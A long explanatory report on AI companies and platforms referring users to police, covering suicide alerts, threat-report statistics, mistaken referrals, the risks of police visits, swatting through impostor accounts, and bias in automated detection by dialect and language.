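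Zuckerberg described the 3,500 as people "who needed help," but he did not say how anyone had established that. They may have included people who had only posted a gloomy song lyric as well as people minutes from death. *The New York Times* reviewed four police reports and found signs that the program did not always work as intended, but four reports are far too few to show how often it failed. *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance* found no publicly available research on the system's accuracy, scale or effectiveness, and noted criticism that Facebook had not confronted the danger police can pose to distressed people, particularly if they are Black.

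Crisis Text Line, a counseling service for young people, reported sending police or other emergency workers to users' homes more than 11,500 times, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2018), a health law center at Harvard. That total is larger than Facebook's, but the referrals differ because people who text a crisis line have asked for help, and a counselor can learn more about their situation before calling anyone.

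Critics wanted Facebook's suicide-prediction algorithms to meet the standards of medical research. The Petrie-Flom Center objected that Facebook kept its algorithms as trade secrets, whereas medical researchers who study suicide prediction submit their work to ethics boards and publish it. An opinion paper in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* called for outside expert review and informed consent from the people whose data Facebook collected. Toomey replied in *On Social Suicide Prevention, Don’t Let the Perfect be the Enemy* that regulating the algorithm like medicine was "misguided and alarmist".

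Requiring consent could exclude some of the people who most need help, since someone planning suicide may not agree to monitoring. But police could have told Facebook how many wellness checks found a person in danger, and Facebook could have published that number without excluding anyone.

Measuring whether the checks save lives is much harder. Facebook could compare users who narrowly met its standard for calling the police with users who narrowly missed it, because the two groups should be otherwise similar. Suppose 1% of these users would die by suicide within a year without a police visit, and a visit halves that risk. Researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Facebook reached only 3,500 people in a year, and most of them were probably not borderline cases, so the study would take several years even for Facebook. A single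 school district could never do it, and OpenAI couldn't do a similar study of violence at its present rate of referrals.

### Threat reports in Germany

The reporting duty in the EU's Digital Services Act has produced few reports in Germany. The German government's first annual count for parliament, *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten*, lists 1,789 reports that companies sent directly to the federal criminal police (BKA) between October 2023 and December 2024. By comparison, the BKA received 207,453 child abuse reports through NCMEC in 2024 alone.

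Few of the 1,789 reports were warnings of an attack. About 1,250 seemed to involve a crime, and 1,055 of those concerned sexual offenses, nearly all against children and teenagers. Another 62 concerned offenses against personal freedom, a category that includes threats, and 7 concerned offenses against life. Companies also sent 18 reports about possible suicides, which involve no crime and which the law does not require them to report.

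The table follows the reports from 2024.

| Stage | Reports | Share of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| Received by the BKA | 1,773 | 100% |
| Relevant to police (apparent crime or suicide risk) | 1,258 | 71% |
| BKA found which local force was responsible | about 807 | 46% |
| Led to a charge | unknown | unknown |

The government puts the third row at 64.15% of reports. That percentage gives a whole number of reports, 807, only if it is a share of the 1,258 relevant ones. The BKA could therefore work out where to send fewer than half of all the reports it received. The government mostly blames poor information from the companies. Even when the BKA can identify the responsible force, officers may know which city an account belongs to without knowing who used it.

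A relevance rate of 71% is far better than Lawrence's, but the companies had an easier job. A chat message asking a child for sexual pictures is itself evidence of a crime, while a reviewer who reads an angry conversation with a chatbot usually has to predict what the user will do. The German figures therefore give little reason to expect that 71% of chatbot referrals would be useful.

German officials complain of too few reports rather than too many. Three smaller companies, the chat services Knuddels and Deutscher Chat and the web host Hetzner, sent 1,551 of the 1,789 reports. The largest platforms together sent 95. The BKA's president, Holger Münch, has also criticized the largest platforms for reporting only 61 cases of dangerous content in a year and has called for fines, according to heise online's *BKA*.

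In 2024 the largest platforms sent 127,359 of the child abuse reports that reached the BKA through NCMEC, but only 82 reports directly to the BKA. One likely reason is that US law specifies what they must report and fines them if they don't, whereas the European rule is vague about which crimes it covers. Another is that software can match a known illegal image much more easily than it can recognize a threat. The platforms may also have sent some reports to other German authorities, since the law does not oblige them to use the BKA. The vague European rule seems to have brought Germany hundreds of irrelevant reports from small companies and few direct reports of any kind from big ones.

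The BKA's central reporting office for illegal online content handles many more cases. The Bundesregierung's *Transparenz, Kontrolle und Neutralität der externen Meldestrukturen* (2025) counts 36,015 reports between January 2024 and June 2025. Two hotlines where the public can report posts supplied 85% of them. Most of the reports were about posts on X and Facebook. The office judged the content potentially criminal in 87% of the reports it assessed.

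That apparently impressive accuracy was in judging whether posts were illegal, not whether their authors were dangerous. The office found a responsible German authority for 20,425 cases. Nearly nine in ten involved incitement to hatred, insults or defamation aimed at politicians, or banned symbols such as swastikas. Only 71 fell under the two main laws against making threats. Someone who posts a swastika may well have broken German law, but the police can learn very little from that about whether he will attack anyone.

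The number of reports also depends heavily on who is looking, so a fall in reports doesn't necessarily mean that there is less hatred. In the first half of 2026 the office received 4,962 reports, down from 11,427 in the same period of 2025. Unternehmen-heute's *BKA* attributes part of the fall to the state of Hesse, which turned its nationwide hotline into an advice center for its own residents.

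The office tells the hotlines every month how it assessed their reports, so that they can improve. But the government told parliament that once a case goes to local police, the BKA receives no information about whether the investigation succeeded or a court convicted anyone, in order to limit the sharing of personal data. The government instead judges the office by how often it finds the right local authority, which doesn't measure how many of the people it refers are harmless.

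## What happens to a person who is reported by mistake?

A mistaken report can lead to a stranger reading the person's private messages, a closed account, a police search, an arrest, a forced stay in a psychiatric hospital or, very rarely, a death. Some of the damage can last long after the police clear the person. Nobody publishes how many mistaken reports lead to each outcome. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases and from research on police visits that weren't prompted by an AI system's report.

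### The father whom Google reported

In February 2021, a toddler in San Francisco had a swollen penis, and a nurse asked his parents to send photographs before a video appointment. A doctor looked at them and prescribed antibiotics. The father's phone had copied the pictures to his Google account, and Google's software flagged them as possible child abuse, *The New York Times* reported in August 2022.

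The pictures were new, so the software could not have matched them to known illegal images. Google also uses a classifier that estimates whether an unfamiliar picture shows abuse, and an innocent picture of a naked child can look much like a criminal one. An employee reviewed the material, and Google reported the father to NCMEC. Google also flagged an older video from his account that showed a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. The father didn't remember the video but thought it probably showed an ordinary family moment.

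Google disabled his account two days after he took the photographs. He lost his e-mail, his contacts and the pictures of his son's early life. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his mobile carrier, and without the number he couldn't receive the security codes he needed to log in to other sites. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google refused to restore the account.

San Francisco police obtained warrants for everything in the father's account, including his searches, messages and location history. The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred and closed the case. He had tried to contact the father, but the phone number and e-mail address no longer worked, so the father learned about the investigation only when a letter arrived in December.

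The police handled this fairly well. They didn't arrest anyone or search the family's home, and the evidence they gathered cleared the father. He sent Google the police report, but Google still refused to restore his account. It told the *Times* that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs, and it pointed to the video. A company can have good reasons to ban someone who has committed no crime, but Google was acting on the same suspicion that the police had investigated with much more evidence. The father was left without a copy of his family's data, although the police had one on a USB drive.

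Google's decision to report the user is easier to defend than its refusal to restore his account. US federal law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and a reviewer who sees a close-up of a child's genitals may have no way to know that a doctor asked for the photo. Keeping the account closed protected nobody once the police had cleared him.

The *Times* found a father in Houston whom Google had also reported that February over photographs taken for a pediatrician. The police cleared him after he showed them his messages with the doctor, but he didn't get his account back either. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021. If 1 in 1,000 of those decisions was wrong, about 270 people lost their accounts by mistake, but the real error rate is unknown.

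Appeals to AI companies rarely succeed either. Anthropic received about 35,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2025 and overturned about 1,000, or roughly 3%. These figures cover bans of every kind. The low success rate could mean that the bans were correct or that Anthropic was reluctant to admit mistakes.

### The Florida "diary" case

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a Florida woman over her alleged threat against the Lee County Sheriff's Office. She could lose far more than her account. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and the sheriff says she later explained that she uses AI like a "diary."

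Prosecutors charged her under Florida Statute 836.10, which covers written threats. The charge is a second-degree felony (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*) with a maximum sentence of 15 years (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Florida Woman Faces Up to 15 Years*). The court appointed a public defender and set her arraignment for November 2, according to Constantin. No news outlet seems to have reported how she pleaded or whether the case is going ahead.

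It is also unclear whether typing to a chatbot breaks this law. The Florida Senate's *2024 Florida Statutes* (2024) forbids sending or transmitting a threat "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person." Messages to Claude arguably fit, because Anthropic's employees could read them and did. Florida's courts have also read the statute broadly. The Third District Court of Appeal noted that it now covers posting a threat on social media even if the post isn't directed at anyone. But people who post on social media usually expect somebody to read their posts. If the law covers any text that a company's staff could open, it might also cover an angry note that someone writes to herself in an online document.

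Her best defense may be that she didn't mean to threaten anyone. *Written Threat to Kill or Do Bodily Injury*, a guide from a Florida defense firm, says that the state must prove the defendant intended a true threat. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors to show at least that the speaker consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. Someone who believed she was writing in a diary would not have been thinking about readers. But a jury might decide that she made up the diary explanation after her arrest.

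Anthropic's decision to report her looks justified on the public evidence, whether or not she is guilty. She allegedly named a target and then, about 20 hours later by the times given in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, said she had a new gun. Deputies could have died if she meant it, so a reviewer couldn't safely assume she was only venting. The police could also quickly check whether she owned a gun.

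The rest of the conversation could change that judgment. Perhaps she had told Claude she was only venting, or had written similar things for months without acting on them. A reviewer who ignored such strong evidence would have over-referred her. But nobody has published the full conversation, and Anthropic had not commented publicly when Constantin wrote about the case.

Perhaps the referral was right but the felony charge was excessive. Deputies could have visited her, asked about the gun and then decided whether she was dangerous. They had good reason to be afraid because their own office was the target, but that also made it harder for them to be impartial.

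A company can sometimes predict what the police will do with a report. McArthur (2022), in *Felony or free speech*, found that police in Lee County had arrested at least 24 children under the same statute in just under three years. The same sheriff's office had accused an autistic 12-year-old of sending a threatening e-mail, and he spent a night in jail. WINK News' *‘Shoddy’ police work led to arrest of autistic child* (2021) blamed the case on poor police work. The harm of a mistaken referral, *C* in the earlier formula, is therefore higher in some counties than in others. A single national threshold will be too low for places where the police arrest people before investigating, unless the company sets it with those places in mind.

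Even if prosecutors drop the charge against the woman and a court seals the file, an employer or landlord can still learn of her arrest in seconds, because national news stories have already named her.

### Anthropic's reports to San Francisco police

Anthropic's reports about threats to its own staff show how much a company may disclose about a user. In the five cases that began in Claude or customer support chats, the details Anthropic gave police included names, e-mail addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses, according to Focal News's summary of police records that the *San Francisco Standard* obtained.

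On July 29, 2026, a user told Claude to call 911 and say that someone was taking 20 pounds of C4, a plastic explosive, to Anthropic's San Francisco office that afternoon. Claude replied with a suicide helpline and the emergency number. Anthropic went to the police the next day. Its analyst told them that the offices were closed that week and that he didn't consider the threat credible because no attack had occurred.

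That report came too late to stop a bombing, and after the best evidence that there would be none. It might still have helped the police find someone who would try again. But the user later complained to the *Standard* about the damage AI does to "people with neurodivergent profiles," which suggests the user may have been a person in distress rather than a bomber. It is unclear whether the police arrested anyone.

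The employee who reported the August threat against Anthropic's chief executive said he wasn't worried for his own safety. He told police that the company takes threats seriously and wanted the incident documented. If the man who made the threat later turned up at the office, an earlier report would help the police understand the danger. But the company could keep its own record without giving his name to the police, and if he was joking, as he says, he now has a police file because of a joke.

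The police also had to rely on Anthropic's description of what the man wrote. Boguslaw, a reporter who is highly critical of the company's security operation, says Anthropic declined to show them the messages, citing its internal policy. According to the police report, Anthropic told officers that the man intended to kill its employees. He had reportedly written that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights." That could easily be a threat to kill, but an officer who hasn't seen the messages can't judge their tone or check whether the summary is fair. Withholding them protected some of the man's privacy but kept police from seeing the evidence most likely to show that he was joking.

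Anthropic's staff did believe one of the threats. In June, a man in Oklahoma who had spent more than $1,000 on credits wanted a refund and couldn't reach a human. He wrote in a support chat that he would come to the office with his pistol. A security employee ran a background check, found a criminal history involving violence and judged the threat credible, although he noted that Anthropic has no office in Oklahoma. The man told the *Standard* that Anthropic "did what it was supposed to do."

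He also said that he still had his account. Anthropic had banned the man in the August case, even though his threat did not worry the employee who reported it. There may be a good explanation, but from outside, the company's view of how dangerous someone is doesn't seem to predict whether it bans him.

Anthropic has reason to be cautious. Days after the August messages, security guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. The company told *The Wall Street Journal* that it follows "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to spot threats that escalate. A list like that may protect its staff, but somebody who was joking has no obvious way to find out that he is on it or to get his name removed.

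### When police visit someone in crisis

When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it refers some users to the police, critics objected that this could send armed officers to people in a mental health crisis, as Al-Sibai reported on the news site Futurism. *The Washington Post* identified 178 cases from 2019 through 2021 in which US police shot and killed someone they had been called to help.

Laniyonu and Goff (2021) estimated that people with serious mental illness were more than ten times as likely as others to experience police force in nine US police departments. The estimate compares whole populations, so it reflects both how often police meet people with serious mental illness and how officers behave towards them. It doesn't measure how much more dangerous a single police visit is for them.

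A wellness check, in which police visit someone who may be at risk, can end in a death even if nobody is in crisis. In October 2019, a man in Fort Worth, Texas, called a non-emergency number because his neighbor's front door was open late at night. Dispatchers described the call to officers as an "open structure," which can suggest a burglary. The neighbor had been playing video games with her nephew when an officer saw her through a window and fatally shot her within seconds. A jury later convicted the officer of manslaughter.

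The caller's concern had become a report of a possible crime by the time it reached the officers. A chatbot referral can pass through more people than that call did. The officer at the door may know only that a technology company thinks the person inside is violent, which is much more frightening than a report of an open door.

Still, the great majority of police visits end without anyone getting hurt. The *Post* counted about 59 deaths a year, which would be 1 in 17,000 visits if US police make a million visits a year to people who may need help. The real number of visits is probably higher. At that rate, if one visit in 1,000 prevents a suicide, the visits save about 17 lives for each person police shoot. Officers also find people who have already taken an overdose, some of whom survive only because somebody called.

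Police can also take someone to a hospital against their will, which may sometimes make suicide more likely. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (2025) studied people in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whom doctors evaluated for involuntary hospitalization. Some doctors hospitalize far more people than others, and patients are assigned to them largely by chance, so the researchers could estimate how hospitalization affected patients whom some doctors would hospitalize and others would not. For these patients, hospitalization nearly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months, adding roughly one death per 100 people. It also nearly doubled their chance of being charged with a violent crime.

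If that estimate is close, an unnecessary hospitalization is far more dangerous than the visit that leads to it. The study covers one county, and its patients were often seriously ill, so the effect could be much smaller for a chatbot user having a bad week. It also provides little evidence about people so clearly in danger that every doctor would admit them. But a looser reporting threshold adds the borderline patients, so a company that reports more doubtful cases can't assume that an unnecessary hospital stay would only waste those people's time.

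Teams without police can make the first visit safer for some people. In June 2020, Denver began sending a clinician and a paramedic to certain emergency calls instead of officers. They answered 748 calls in the first six months, and none led to an arrest. Dee and Pyne (2022) found that reports of the minor crimes the program targeted fell by 34% in the areas it served, while violent crime showed no clear change. CAHOOTS, a similar team in Eugene, Oregon, asked for police backup on about 1% to 2% of its calls in 2019.

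Neither result proves that these teams prevent deaths. The teams mostly took calls that dispatchers considered safe, so police would probably have handled many of them peacefully too. Denver's program excluded calls involving weapons or violence, so it would not have taken most of the threats that OpenAI refers to police. These teams are therefore much more useful for people who might harm themselves than for people who might attack others. They also depend on local money, and CAHOOTS stopped serving Eugene in April 2025 after a funding dispute.

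### Why OpenAI does not refer suicidal adults

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy given the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations. Privacy is a strange reason to treat suicide differently from violence, since a conversation about killing an ex-girlfriend is just as private. A better reason is that violence threatens somebody who hasn't agreed to the risk and may not know about it. A suicidal user can still be persuaded to call a crisis line or a friend, and the police may make things worse.

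The number of people involved would also make routine referrals impractical. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Referring 1% of them would mean 12,000 referrals a week worldwide, compared with the 200 or so that OpenAI made over violence in a quarter. Human crisis counselors are selective too. The US government says fewer than 2% of calls to the national 988 crisis line lead to the dispatch of emergency services.

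But never calling anyone can also do harm. If a user says he has just swallowed a bottle of pills and won't call an ambulance, a crisis line number may not be enough, and he could die even though the company's software correctly identified the danger. The risks of a police visit are small compared with that, and OpenAI could make an exception for such emergencies without reporting everyone who mentions suicide.

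OpenAI has since made an exception for teenagers. In September 2025, its chief executive said that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent. Parents can often check on a child faster than the police can, and they know whether a message is out of character. Contacting parents won't work for every family, since a parent may be the reason the child is in danger.

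The 2025 policy still seems to apply to adults. When OpenAI described its referral process in April 2026, it wrote of notifying the police about imminent and credible risks to other people. That leaves a gap for someone who threatens both himself and others, as the Florida stalker did. OpenAI referred him because of the danger to his former girlfriend, but he had also said he wanted to die, and officers then went to arrest him.

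## Can someone get another person reported on purpose?

Someone probably could, although there appears to be no documented case involving a chatbot. People already send armed police to other people's homes by reporting false emergencies, which is known as swatting. Someone could try to do the same by typing threats into another person's chatbot account so that the AI company reports that person to police. This would be slower and much less reliable than a phone call, but the victim might find it harder to clear their name.

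### How a false emergency can kill

In December 2017, two people playing *Call of Duty* online fell out over a $1.50 bet, according to CBS News. One asked a serial hoax caller in California to swat the other, who had given a false address in Wichita, Kansas. The hoax call led Wichita police to believe that a man at that address had shot his father and was holding his family hostage.

Andrew Finch, 28, lived there and did not know why police were outside. He stepped onto his porch and made a movement that startled the officers, and one of them shot and killed him. A judge later sentenced the caller to 20 years in prison. The gamer who recruited the caller got 15 months, according to *Ohio Gamer Sentenced In Deadly Swatting Case* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Kansas, 2019).

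The officers expected a killer, and Finch came out of the house they had been sent to. He had a few seconds to show them that the call was false, but he didn't know anyone had called. An honest report can also end this way, as one did in Fort Worth, but a swatter picks the story most likely to bring officers with their guns drawn.

Alan Filion, a teenager from Lancaster, California, made more than 375 hoax and threat calls between August 2022 and January 2024, and advertised swatting as a paid service on social media. Some of his calls led officers to enter homes with weapons drawn and detain the people inside. A federal court sentenced him to 48 months in prison in February 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Teenager Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison for Nationwide Swatting Spree*.

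In one call, in July 2023, Filion phoned a police dispatcher in Texas and pretended to be a senior federal law enforcement officer. He gave the officer's home address, claimed to have killed the officer's mother and threatened to kill any police who came. Someone might attempt much the same thing with a chatbot by typing confessions or threats into another person's account.

Hoaxers also target public places. In August 2025, at the start of the school year, a wave of hoax calls reported gunmen at US universities. Universities texted students to "run, hide, fight," and armed officers searched for attackers who didn't exist, according to WHYY's *After Villanova shooting hoax, fake reports of active shooters stir fear*. WHYY counted at least 12 affected campuses, and NewsNation at least 20. Analysts at the Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit that helps public bodies with security, thought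 one online group was very likely responsible for at least 10, according to its *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*.

Police can sometimes spot a hoax. GPAHE, which tracks extremist groups, found that several Michigan police departments recognized calls from a member of that online group as false. GPAHE's researchers also warned one university.

### How often swatting happens

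Nobody knows how common swatting is. Fox News cites a former FBI agent's estimate that incidents rose from 400 in 2011 to more than 1,000 in 2019, but no official body was tracking them at the time. In May 2023, the FBI opened a voluntary shared database for police forces (FBI, 2023). Police had reported more than 550 attempts by early 2024, which The Week's *Hoax callers menace thousands of people a year* called "likely a vast undercount." An independent database recorded more than 770 incidents at schools alone in 2023. Filion's calls would equal about two-thirds of the FBI's total, although the two counts cover different periods.

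The best recent evidence is a survey of emergency call centers described in the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). Of 766 respondents, 641 said they had dealt with at least one swatting incident in the past year, and 65 said they had dealt with none. The other 60 couldn't say because their centers had no way to track swatting incidents.

Of the 641 call centers, 473 reported one to five incidents, 100 reported six to ten, and 68 reported more than ten. Counting the lowest number in each range gives a total of 1,821 incidents in a year (473 × 1 + 100 × 6 + 68 × 11). The national figure could be several times higher, since thousands of call centers didn't take part. But centers that had dealt with hoaxes may have been more likely to respond, and some incidents may be counted twice because one hoax can involve several centers. Agencies also define swatting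 differently, and some log it as a "false alarm."

### Threats from somebody else's account

An impostor could open a chatbot account in another person's name, or use a borrowed or stolen one. In *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, Al-Sibai asked how OpenAI would guard against swatters who pretend to be someone else. The company had not replied when the article came out.

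Strangers may already be getting into people's chatbot accounts. ABC7 San Francisco's *Martinez man says his AI was hacked* (2026) describes a California man who found unauthorized charges in euros and traced them to his Claude account. Anthropic said the Claude app had not caused the problem. Anyone who gets into a paid account can write under its owner's name and billing details, though nothing suggests that anyone typed threats in this man's name.

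No case has been documented, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a victim would tell police that he hadn't written the messages, and a guilty person might say the same. In the cases that reporters have covered, the people referred have mostly said that they were joking, angry or writing a diary, which suggests that the companies usually identify the right person. The risk from impostors is still plausible. If they caused 1 in 100 of OpenAI's referrals, that would affect about eight people a year at the current rate.

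### What a company knows about who typed a message

A company typically knows a good deal about an account and much less about who is using it at a given moment.

| Information | What it can establish | How it can point to the wrong person or place |
|---|---|---|
| E-mail address | Which mailbox the account uses | The mailbox may not belong to the person it seems to name |
| Phone number | Which phone line the account uses | A relative may hold the line, or it may have a new owner |
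| Payment details | Whose card pays, and a billing address | A parent, an employer or a victim of card theft may be paying, and the address may be out of date |
| Network (IP) address | Which internet connection carried the message | A household, a café or many customers of one provider may share it, and its apparent location may be wrong |
| Device | Which phone or computer sent the message | Anyone using the device looks the same |

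E-mail, phone and payment details are mostly evidence about who set up the account. The network address and the device are better evidence of who sent a particular threat, because the company records them when the message arrives. But a network address traced to a house with four residents doesn't show which of them typed the message.

Locations are especially easy to get wrong because an AI company can only estimate where a network address is. In 2016, the journalist Kashmir Hill reported that a mapping company had more than 600 million network addresses it couldn't locate precisely, and had assigned them all to a Kansas farm near the middle of the United States. Police and federal agents kept turning up there to look for criminals, runaways and suicidal people.

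A billing address may be no better. When Anthropic reported the July 2026 bomb threat against its San Francisco office, the billing address it gave police was a P.O. box, according to Focal News. A P.O. box isn't a home, so officers may search public records for a home address and could end up at a place the person left years ago.

Even so, these clues can work well together. *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?* (Kim, 2026) describes a South Korean man in his forties who disliked one of Claude's answers on November 24 and wrote that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. Anthropic told the FBI, which contacted the Korean police. The police used his network address to find him.

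Officers went to his apartment on December 2 while a police special operations unit stood by. They found no explosives. The man said he had been angry and had sworn at the chatbot as a joke, and the police closed the case on the spot. They had the right man and handled him calmly, but they could easily have gone to the same apartment if a guest had typed the threat over his internet connection.

### How a referral compares with a hoax call

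A phone call can bring armed officers within minutes, at a time the caller chooses. A chatbot referral takes much longer. The Korean police arrived after eight days, and Anthropic took from Friday to Tuesday to report the threat against its chief executive. In the Florida stalking case, the sheriff's office had the file for about six days before it arrested the man, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). Officers who have several days can look up who lives at an address before they go, which the police in Wichita had no time to do.

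An impostor also can't count on a referral. Software has to flag the messages, a reviewer has to believe them, and the impostor would not know whether either had happened. His logins would leave records that police could use to find him.

A company's report may carry more authority than an anonymous call, though. Police may assume that the company's reviewers have already ruled out a hoax, when the reviewers may have judged only the words and not who wrote them. An FBI notice from August 2026 lists signs of a hoax, such as a single call about an emergency that many people should have witnessed, or a caller who can't answer detailed questions. Neither sign helps with a chatbot referral, because a genuine plan typed in private would probably also reach police through only one report, and no officer can question the person at the keyboard.

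The victim may also find it harder to prove his innocence. Officers who go to a supposed hostage scene soon learn that there are no hostages. But if a man is reported for threatening to shoot his coworkers next month, officers can't clear him by finding nothing wrong at his house. In states such as Florida, the message itself may be a crime, so he has to convince police that somebody else typed it.

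The most likely culprit may therefore be someone with a private grudge, such as an ex-partner who wants the victim arrested or fired. That person might not mind waiting a week. The abuse would then be closer to planting evidence than to swatting. Raising the threshold for referrals prevents many other mistaken reports, but it would do little to stop this abuse, because someone inventing a threat can make it as explicit as they like.

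### Checks that would help

Before referring a user, reviewers could compare the session containing the threats with the account's earlier use. An unfamiliar device, a login from another country or a sudden change of language would suggest an intruder. OpenAI's reviewers already have records of a user's past behavior, so the check might take only minutes. It should work fairly well against strangers, but poorly against a housemate who uses the owner's laptop at home, because the device and connection would match.

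Companies can also check who their users are. Since July 8, 2026, Anthropic's privacy policy has let it require some users to submit government identification and a selfie, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. These checks make it harder to run an account in someone else's name, but they don't show who is typing months later. They also require the company to collect scans of people's faces, which is a lot to ask of users to prevent a kind of abuse that nobody has yet documented.

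Police are better able to confirm an identity. They can ask the internet provider whose connection it was, find out who lives at the address, and look for evidence that doesn't come from the AI company. In the Florida stalking case, the woman's saved texts tied the man to the chats much more firmly than an account name could. Detectives can compare chats with evidence like this only if they have the messages, and Anthropic withheld them in the case of the threat against its chief executive.

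The Public Safety Threat Alliance recommends that call centers arrange contacts at schools and businesses in advance, so that a dispatcher can check what is happening before sending an armed team. A private home rarely has such a contact, but officers could often phone the person or speak to a relative first. They may have to skip these steps if the messages describe an attack within the hour.

Whatever checks a company makes, it should tell police how sure it is that it has named the right person, as well as how sure it is that the threat is serious. Suppose reviewers think there is a 20% chance that a threat is serious and a 70% chance that the person they are naming wrote it. If the two are independent, the chance that he wrote a serious threat is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, which could easily justify a referral. But there is also a 30% chance that he didn't write the messages. If officers know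 that, they have a good reason to begin by asking him whether anyone else uses his account.

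## Do automated reports fall more heavily on some groups?

Automated reports probably do fall more heavily on some groups, but outsiders can't measure this for chatbots because no AI company appears to publish its referrals by race, religion, language or disability. The evidence comes from other systems, including software that detects abusive posts, school monitoring, a British counterterrorism program and software used to decide where police patrol.

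Inequality can enter when software flags a message, when a reviewer decides whether to refer the user, and when police choose how to respond, and the gaps at each stage multiply. Suppose software flags harmless people from one group twice as often as other harmless people, reviewers are 1.2 times as likely to refer them after a flag, and police are 1.5 times as likely to arrest them after a referral. A harmless member of that group is then 3.6 times as likely to be arrested (2 × 1.2 × 1.5). Reviewers who treat every group equally wouldn't undo the software's bias. If they dismissed 99% of the false flags from every group, the group with twice as many false flags would still have twice as many mistaken referrals.

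### Dialect

Software for detecting abusive language can penalize Black Americans for how they write. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that the people who labeled tweets as training data tended to rate African American English as more toxic, and that software trained on those labels learned to do the same. It was up to twice as likely to label tweets by self-identified African Americans as offensive as it was to label other people's that way. Labelers called fewer tweets offensive when they were told which dialect a tweet was probably in, so part of the problem was that they had misread harmless slang.

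*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on biased moderation, describes a study in which researchers trained classifiers on five collections of labeled tweets and found racial bias in all five. It also describes a 2018 finding that words for a group of people can become false signs of abuse. If "gay" appears mostly in insults in the training data, software may learn to flag a man who mentions that he is gay.

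More recent tests have found similar problems. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model scored texts in African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as texts in standard American English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested software that detects emotions. On texts with many features of African American English, the best models more often detected anger that human readers did not, and less often mistakenly detected joy. This is worrying for threat detection because a reviewer who mistakes bluntness for anger will rate the risk too high.

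*Not Safe for All* (2026) tested the safety filters of image generators on five English dialects. One filter wrongly blocked harmless requests in Chicano English 28 percentage points more often than in standard American English. Adding a similar number of typing errors to the same requests did not produce the same gap, so the filters were reacting to the dialect and not just to unfamiliar spelling. Indian English made almost no difference.

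One of the filters in *Not Safe for All* also missed slightly more of the toxic requests in dialect. If threat detectors do the same, they will give less protection to victims of threats made in dialect, who will often belong to the same community as the person threatening them. Simply making the software less sensitive to a dialect could therefore hurt the people this change is meant to help.

Large language models can still be unfair, even though they understand context much better than older toxicity detectors. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, showed models texts in African American English or standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked them to judge the writers. In hypothetical trials, the models were more likely to convict the speakers of African American English. Larger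 models and models trained with human feedback expressed less open racism but had more of this hidden prejudice. A company that checks only whether its model says offensive things about Black people could miss this prejudice.

The models in that study are now several generations old, but human feedback may still be part of the problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models, which score a chatbot's possible answers during training. The reward models matched human preferences 4% less accurately on texts in African American Language, and often gave those texts lower scores than equivalent ones in mainstream English.

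None of these studies tested the software that OpenAI or Anthropic uses to find threats. That software looks for plans to hurt people, which are usually more distinctive than rude words, so its bias could be much smaller. But even a small bias can matter a lot when flags are rare. Ghimire makes the related point that an apparently neutral threshold can turn a difference in scores into discrimination.

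Suppose the software gives every message a danger score, and the scores of harmless messages follow a bell curve. The company sets the threshold so that the software flags 1 in 10,000 harmless messages from most users. If harmless messages in one dialect score 0.3 standard deviations higher on average, the software flags about 3 in 10,000 of them, three times the rate for most users. If the company instead set the threshold to flag 1 in 10, the same bias would raise the rate for that dialect to only 1.6 times the rate for most users. Real scores may not follow a bell curve, but testing ordinary messages at a low threshold could make threat detection look much fairer than it is.

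### Other languages

Translation errors can be worse, because a reviewer who relies on the translation can't easily catch them. In October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with the Arabic for "good morning." Facebook's software translated this into Hebrew as "attack them." Israeli police arrested him before any Arabic-speaking officer had read the post, and held him for several hours before they realized the mistake, *Haaretz* reported.

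Translation has improved a lot since then, and a current model would almost certainly translate that caption correctly. Idioms, insults between friends and jokes about local politics are still harder. A reviewer in San Francisco reading a conversation in Korean or Tagalog may understand every word and still not know whether people in the user's country say such things when they are joking.

A company's choice of which languages to scan can also make reports fall more heavily on some groups. In 2022, the consultancy BSR examined how Meta had moderated posts about Israel and the Palestinians during fighting the year before. It found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic content per user than Hebrew content, and had left up more Hebrew content that broke its rules. One reason was that Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. An AI company that builds a good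 threat detector for one language and a poor one for another could unintentionally treat speakers of the two languages just as unequally.

### Students under monitoring

Most of the evidence about which students are harmed by school monitoring comes from surveys by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group that campaigns against such monitoring. In the group's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 44% of teachers reported that monitoring had led police to contact students. One likely reason is that some schools send after-hours alerts straight to police. Of the teachers whose schools monitored students outside school hours, 37% said that police received those alerts directly.

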